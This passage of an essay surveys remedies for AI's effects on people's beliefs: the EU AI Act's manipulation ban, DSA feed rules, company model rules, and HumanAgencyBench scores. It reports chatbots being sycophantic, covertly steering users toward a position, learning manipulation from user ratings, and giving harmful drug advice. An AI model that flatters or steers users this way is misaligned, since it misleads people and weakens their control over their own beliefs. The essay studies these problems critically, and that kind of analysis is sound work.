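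They offer this as a possibility, not a finding. There is some evidence on politics. Luettgau and colleagues found in 2025 that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet oneself. People who already search well therefore gain little, and the benefit for democracy would come from those who can't or wouldn't bother.

### What makes the difference?

The Habermas Machine collects a group's opinions and returns a statement summarising them to the group, which is the same kind of loop that leads to lock-in under Qiu and colleagues' model. But participants knew that the statement came from their own opinions, so they had no reason to treat it as independent evidence. If the organisers had presented it as an expert's verdict, people might have counted their own views twice, as they do in the model. Participants could also criticise the statement and vote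 against it, and the process stopped after two rounds.

A chatbot's default answer on rent control offers less protection. The user can argue with it, but she can't see whose opinions shaped it, and her objection usually changes only her own conversation. This matters less if she also reads a local newspaper and talks to her neighbours, because the chatbot's mistakes are then only some of the ones she might pick up, and other voters will pick up different ones.

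*LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* cites Wihbey's argument that democracy needs new input, including preferences that people may not have revealed yet. Suppose landlords in one town find a way around the rent rules that nobody has written about. A tenant can describe it during a deliberation, and the group can address it in its statement. A chatbot that relies on older text can't mention it until someone has written about it.

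## Which remedies protect epistemic agency?

A tenant can correct a group's statement at a public meeting, but she has much less say over a chatbot's default answer or the order of posts in her feed. Laws, company rules, product design and teaching could make her beliefs more accurate or give her more control over them, but one doesn't guarantee the other. For example, instructing a chatbot to be accurate greatly weakened its promotion of conspiracy theories, but the people who talked to it had no say in that instruction. A chatbot that states only facts can also still mislead through its selection of facts. A button that turns off personalised ranking gives people more control but may leave them with less reliable posts.

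### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some kinds of manipulation by AI. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that authorities began enforcing it on 2 August 2026. Companies that violate the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

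The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which a case must meet:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
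4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. These guidelines are not binding. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

In some ways the ban is broad. It covers manipulation that nobody intended. The Commission mentions systems that learn manipulative techniques because people rate the results highly, which is close to how chatbots become sycophantic. The ban also covers influence that people notice but can't resist, so it avoids Klenk's objection to defining manipulation as hidden influence. True statements may count too, because the Commission draws on EU consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation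 distorts a person's decision. A sycophantic chatbot that states only facts is therefore not automatically exempt, although the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the company took appropriate precautions.

Most steering of beliefs nevertheless falls outside the ban because of the conditions on behaviour and harm. Suppose a company secretly instructs its chatbot to argue for a universal basic income, much as Velez and colleagues did in their eight-week experiment. A regulator might well call the hidden instruction a manipulative technique, but the effect in that experiment was barely detectable, and the Commission excludes minor influences. Even if the chatbot changed someone's vote, the harm would normally have to be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and voting differently is none of these. The Commission mentions harm to society mainly as something that can add to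 individual harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* makes a similar point about political targeting, which could affect citizens significantly without causing them significant harm.

A European case like that of Eugene Torres, who took more ketamine on a chatbot's advice, would fit the ban much better. The Commission's examples include a wellbeing chatbot that pushes users to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack. Even then, a regulator would have to show that the chatbot's manipulation plausibly led to the harm, and the company could argue that it had taken reasonable precautions.

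The Commission says the ban is meant to protect people's autonomy, but the ban also requires harm, so a loss of autonomy is not enough to trigger it. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help users quit smoking, which falls outside the ban because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. A user who had not agreed to those techniques would still have lost some control over her decision.

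Keeping the ban narrow makes sense. If it covered every influence on political opinion, regulators would have to decide which arguments had influenced voters improperly, and companies facing such large fines might stop their chatbots from discussing politics at all. The ban is a reasonable defence against the most harmful manipulation, but it does little to improve the accuracy of most people's beliefs or their control over what they believe.

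### Does it help to know that the source is an AI?

The AI Act also requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and requires labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. Authorities began enforcing these rules in August 2026 too, EUbusiness reports. Some American states have similar rules for companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company. A law California passed in 2025 requires operators to disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise take it for a human. They must also remind users they know are minors to take a break at least every three hours. New York requires operators to remind all users during long conversations that they aren't talking to a human. Both states also require operators to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.

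Notices that tell people they are dealing with an AI protect them from impersonation, as when a scammer uses a synthetic voice to pose as a relative. But they probably do little against sycophancy or persuasion. Torres, for example, knew he was talking to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation influenced people just as much when they thought it came from an AI. A label might even make some people easier to persuade, since Tomaino's participants argued back less when they believed they were facing an AI.

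Telling people how a chatbot selects what it tells them would be more useful. Knowing this greatly reduced delusions in Chandra and colleagues' simulations, but real people may find the knowledge harder to use, since warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence. A general warning also leaves people to guess what the chatbot left out. A chatbot told to defend one side could instead disclose that instruction and offer its best case for the other side, which would give the user something to check.

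### Choosing a different feed

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with feeds more directly. Platforms' terms and conditions must explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and any options users have for changing them. The largest services must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. They can comply, for example, by offering a feed that shows posts from accounts a user follows, newest first.

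The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines that about 10% of the EU's population visit each month, and the European Commission enforces those rules itself (Peers, 2026). In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of these services as a very large search engine.

The option without profiling is of little use if a company hides it or keeps asking people to switch back. Under *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which the European Data Protection Board adopted in September, platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging users towards profiling and respect their choice. While a user has profiling turned off, the platform should also stop collecting and processing data to profile them.

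This gives people more control over their feeds, but experiments give little reason to expect that it will make their beliefs more accurate. Facebook's chronological feed did not make people better informed about politics. People who turned off X's algorithm kept much the same opinions and kept following much the same kinds of accounts. X would therefore give users more control if it also showed them which of those accounts they had discovered through its algorithm, so that they could decide whether to keep following them.

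It's less clear what such an option would do for a chatbot. It might stop ChatGPT from tailoring its search results to a stored profile, but it wouldn't stop a chatbot from being sycophantic about an opinion the user has just typed.

### When the feed itself is the risk

Under the DSA, the largest services must also assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to society. In November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that TikTok's recommender system appeared to break the law because of its "rabbit hole effect". As Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) explains, the system treats repeated viewing as a sign of interest, so someone who keeps watching videos about weight loss or sadness is shown more of them, even if they make her feel worse. TikTok disputes the finding, which could lead to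 a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission is concerned about mental health, not political belief, where the evidence of rabbit holes is weaker. But the case is still relevant to epistemic agency, because a person may watch something repeatedly when she can't look away, and a system that treats this as a preference gives her more of what she might want to avoid. A clear option to stop similar recommendations would give her more control without anyone else deciding which videos are good for her.

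Enforcement has been slow. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts this as the fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, none of which has yet had far-reaching consequences for the company. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission also issued a finding against Meta over features of Facebook and Instagram, including endless scrolling and personalised recommendations.

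The Digital Markets Act, another EU law, limits how the most powerful platforms can rank products and services. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) compare platforms' recommendations with those an independent adviser would give, and list fifteen other aims, some commercial and some concerned with influence, that could make the two differ. They conclude that the law protects certain choices from a platform's power to steer users, but does not regulate that power itself.

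### What companies tell their models to do

Companies' own rules cover much more everyday steering than the AI Act's ban. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, models must not steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints count as steering. A separate rule bars models from flattering users or agreeing with them all the time. Together, these rules would forbid most of what a factual sycophant does, even if every statement it made were true.

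Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. The constitution also allows for reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it.

Both documents therefore address control as well as accuracy. But the companies write these rules themselves and can change them, and their models may not follow them. Recent models from both companies were among those that favoured the user's leaning in Conlon and Schwardmann's tests.

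### HumanAgencyBench

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether 25 models support human agency, which it defines as a person's capacity to willfully shape her future by acting in her environment. This is broader than epistemic agency, but several of the tests concern beliefs or reasoning. A language model wrote 500 simulated user messages for each of six behaviours. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each reply, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

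| Behaviour | The simulated user's message | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Describes an unusual value that conflicts with a conventional benefit, such as money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a paragraph full of information | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for help in working something out without being told the answer | 33.5% |
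| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship with the model | 33.0% |
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out information the model needs | 24.2% |

When a student asked for guidance without the answer, the typical model explained the steps and then gave the answer anyway. Most models also failed to correct a false claim in a message, though they didn't repeat it.

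The results also show that models can support accuracy without supporting user control. xAI's models were the best at correcting misinformation, with an average score of 50.6%, but the worst at leaving important decisions to the user, at 17.8%. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall and scored 59.5% on leaving decisions to the user, but they were the worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1% compared with 56.2% for Meta's models.

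The test of value manipulation is the hardest to interpret. The simulated users cared a lot about things like palindromes, and a model did well if it accepted such a value and helped the user act on it, but badly if it steered the user towards money instead. But a good friend would at least mention how much money the user was giving up, and it isn't always obvious when mentioning this becomes steering.

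More capable models did not reliably score higher. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, but the later Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 12.7%. The earlier model's score shows that the later model's low score didn't come from a technical limit. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that companies may have incentives to stop building models that refuse close relationships.

To check the grading, the researchers had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, agreement between o3's scores and the average human rating was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between individual raters and the average of the others. o3 therefore matched the group's opinion more closely than a typical rater did, but the low agreement among raters shows that people disagree a good deal about what supports agency.

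The benchmark tests single replies in English to artificial messages, so it can't detect influence that builds up over a long conversation. It also measures how models behave but not how they affect the people who use them. Companies have since replaced most of the tested models, and the researchers warn against treating the scores as a target.

### Slowing people down

A product can also make people think before they accept an answer. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, such as making people wait for an AI's advice or commit to their own answer before seeing it. People relied less on wrong advice than they did when the AI explained its recommendations, but they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. Rewards and feedback also made people somewhat more careful in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments.

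These measures help with both accuracy and control, because people use their own judgement to reject a wrong answer. But they also inconvenience people. Few would accept a delay every time they asked for a recipe, so a company might use delays only for questions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as medical ones.

### Presenting the other side

A chatbot could instead challenge whatever its user believes. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, this moderated participants' political views, but the participants thought the chatbot was biased, and many would probably switch to a more agreeable one.

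Always disagreeing with people is also a poor way to inform them. In Batista and Griffiths' guessing game, players did worse with examples chosen to contradict them than with random ones. A chatbot that always disagrees still selects evidence according to the user's opinion, as a sycophantic one does. It would usually be better to present the evidence in roughly the proportions in which it exists, and to argue against the user when she asks.

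### Teaching people to check

Teaching can give people control that doesn't depend on any company's design. In a field study published in 2022, Sam Wineburg and colleagues gave American high school students six lessons in "lateral reading", which means leaving an unfamiliar website to find out what other sources say about it. These students improved more at judging online sources than students who had their usual lessons.

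Chatbot users could benefit from the same habit. The ChatGPT users in Mittal and colleagues' diary study rarely described checking a claim against another source. But a chatbot's answer often has no obvious author or publisher to look up, so students would have to learn to identify and check the most important claim. They could also learn to ask for hints before answers, as the more successful AI users did in Liu and colleagues' experiment on fractions.

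### Coeckelbergh's three proposals

Coeckelbergh recommends education, regulation and structural reform. He notes that education policy tends to focus on digital skills and neglect how people form beliefs. He wants people to learn to use varied sources, including scientific evidence, and also suggests teaching moral knowledge. For Claire, that might mean learning why racism is wrong as well as why the evidence doesn't support it. But people in echo chambers may distrust whatever sources a teacher suggests.

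Coeckelbergh proposes regulation aimed at powerful states as well as large companies. It would prevent the widespread use of AI to manipulate beliefs and stop anyone from exploiting people whose epistemic agency is already weak. The proposal goes further than the AI Act because it treats epistemic agency as worth protecting in itself and does not require a further harm.

Coeckelbergh thinks that education and regulation can succeed only alongside wider efforts to deal with power and inequality. This is too strong in general, because students can learn to check a website without any change in social structure. It is more plausible for Claire, whose neighbours, school and online companions all helped sustain her belief. The proposal is hard to test because he doesn't specify which reforms would help most.

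### Who decides what people should see?

All these remedies face the objection that whoever decides what people should see is also steering them. If a regulator required Claire's feed to include posts against racism, an official or an engineer would have to choose the posts. Her beliefs might become more accurate, but she would have no more control over the selection than before.

The objection is weaker against remedies that leave the content alone. A rule that platforms must explain their ranking and offer an alternative doesn't favour any conclusion. Neither does a lesson in checking sources, which Claire could use on her teacher's claims as well as a propagandist's. But even these remedies are not entirely neutral. Every feed needs a default order, and most people will probably keep it, so whoever sets it still has considerable influence.

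Some remedies have to favour a conclusion. A chatbot that follows a rule to be accurate about vaccines will tell people that vaccines don't cause autism, because the evidence shows this. The company can leave users with more control by showing them the rule, the evidence and the source of each claim. Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems for tracing the origin of information, and want AI systems to be open to being proved wrong. Users could then dispute the answer on its merits, which they couldn't do if the chatbot had quietly left out anything that might encourage their doubts.

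Some people who are given control will use it to choose flattery. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, many preferred the sycophantic chatbot. Forbidding that choice would make their beliefs more accurate in some cases, but it would override a preference that many of them might defend. A company could let them choose an agreeable tone while requiring the chatbot to mention important evidence against what they believe, since one-sided facts seem to change people's views more than validation does.
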